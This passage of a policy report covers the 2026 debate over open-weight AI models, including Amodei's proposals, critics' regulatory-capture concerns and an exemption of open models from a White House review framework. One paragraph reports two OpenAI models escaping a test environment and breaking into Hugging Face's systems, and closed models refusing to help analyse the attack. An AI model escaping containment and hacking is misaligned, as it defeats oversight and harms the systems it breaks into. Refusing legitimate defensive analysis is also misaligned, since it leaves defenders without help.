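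His second concern, which applies to open models from any country, is that people could use a capable model for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The developer of an open model can hardly monitor its use and cannot withdraw the weights. Banning American businesses from using such models would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei asked for three measures instead:

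- stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

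OpenAI's position was less specific. A spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which the company did not describe (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). The spokesperson also said that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness". Brockman said OpenAI had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese models, according to AskFuzz. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was much more hostile in a post on X, warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Axios' headline fits Ball's post better than the spokesperson's statements, although OpenAI shared Anthropic's objection to distillation.

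Critics suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". He noted that he had raised the same concerns in an essay six months earlier, so he didn't invent them in response to Kimi K3. But Anthropic was already selling closed models when he wrote the essay, so its date doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

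Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic's business in some ways. With fewer chips and less distillation, Chinese developers and their open models would probably fall further behind. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too. In Massachusetts, it supported a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. As Sacks points out, a large company can afford such tests more easily than a start-up can. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups, but Reflection would lose that exemption if it caught up.

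Supporters of open models, such as Nvidia, also have commercial interests. Nvidia argued that closed models could be misused too, and a recent incident is a strong example. Between 9 and 13 July, two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment carried out 17,600 hacking actions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack for security reasons, so it used open models on its own computers. The incident shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, but it doesn't address Amodei's point that the developer of an open model can't take it back.

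### The exemption from security reviews

In early August, the administration showed AI companies its framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on it said it covered only closed models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*), so outsiders could not check its wording.

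President Trump signed the executive order behind the framework on 2 June (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. This confirms that the reviews are voluntary, but the order does not mention open weights, so it does not confirm that open models are exempt.

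The exemption may also be temporary. On 4 August, officials told companies that they were considering whether to include open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). But the administration also wants other countries to adopt American open models, an aim that Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) attributed to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

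Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to catch up with Opus 4.5, and a 30-day review could delay a closed model by about a fifth of that time. Ramkumar reported that OpenAI had delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework. Beam probably gained nothing from the exemption, because it is so far behind the best models that its hacking abilities would not have required a review. The exemption could matter for the larger model that Reflection plans to release in early 2027, if that model comes much closer to the best models.
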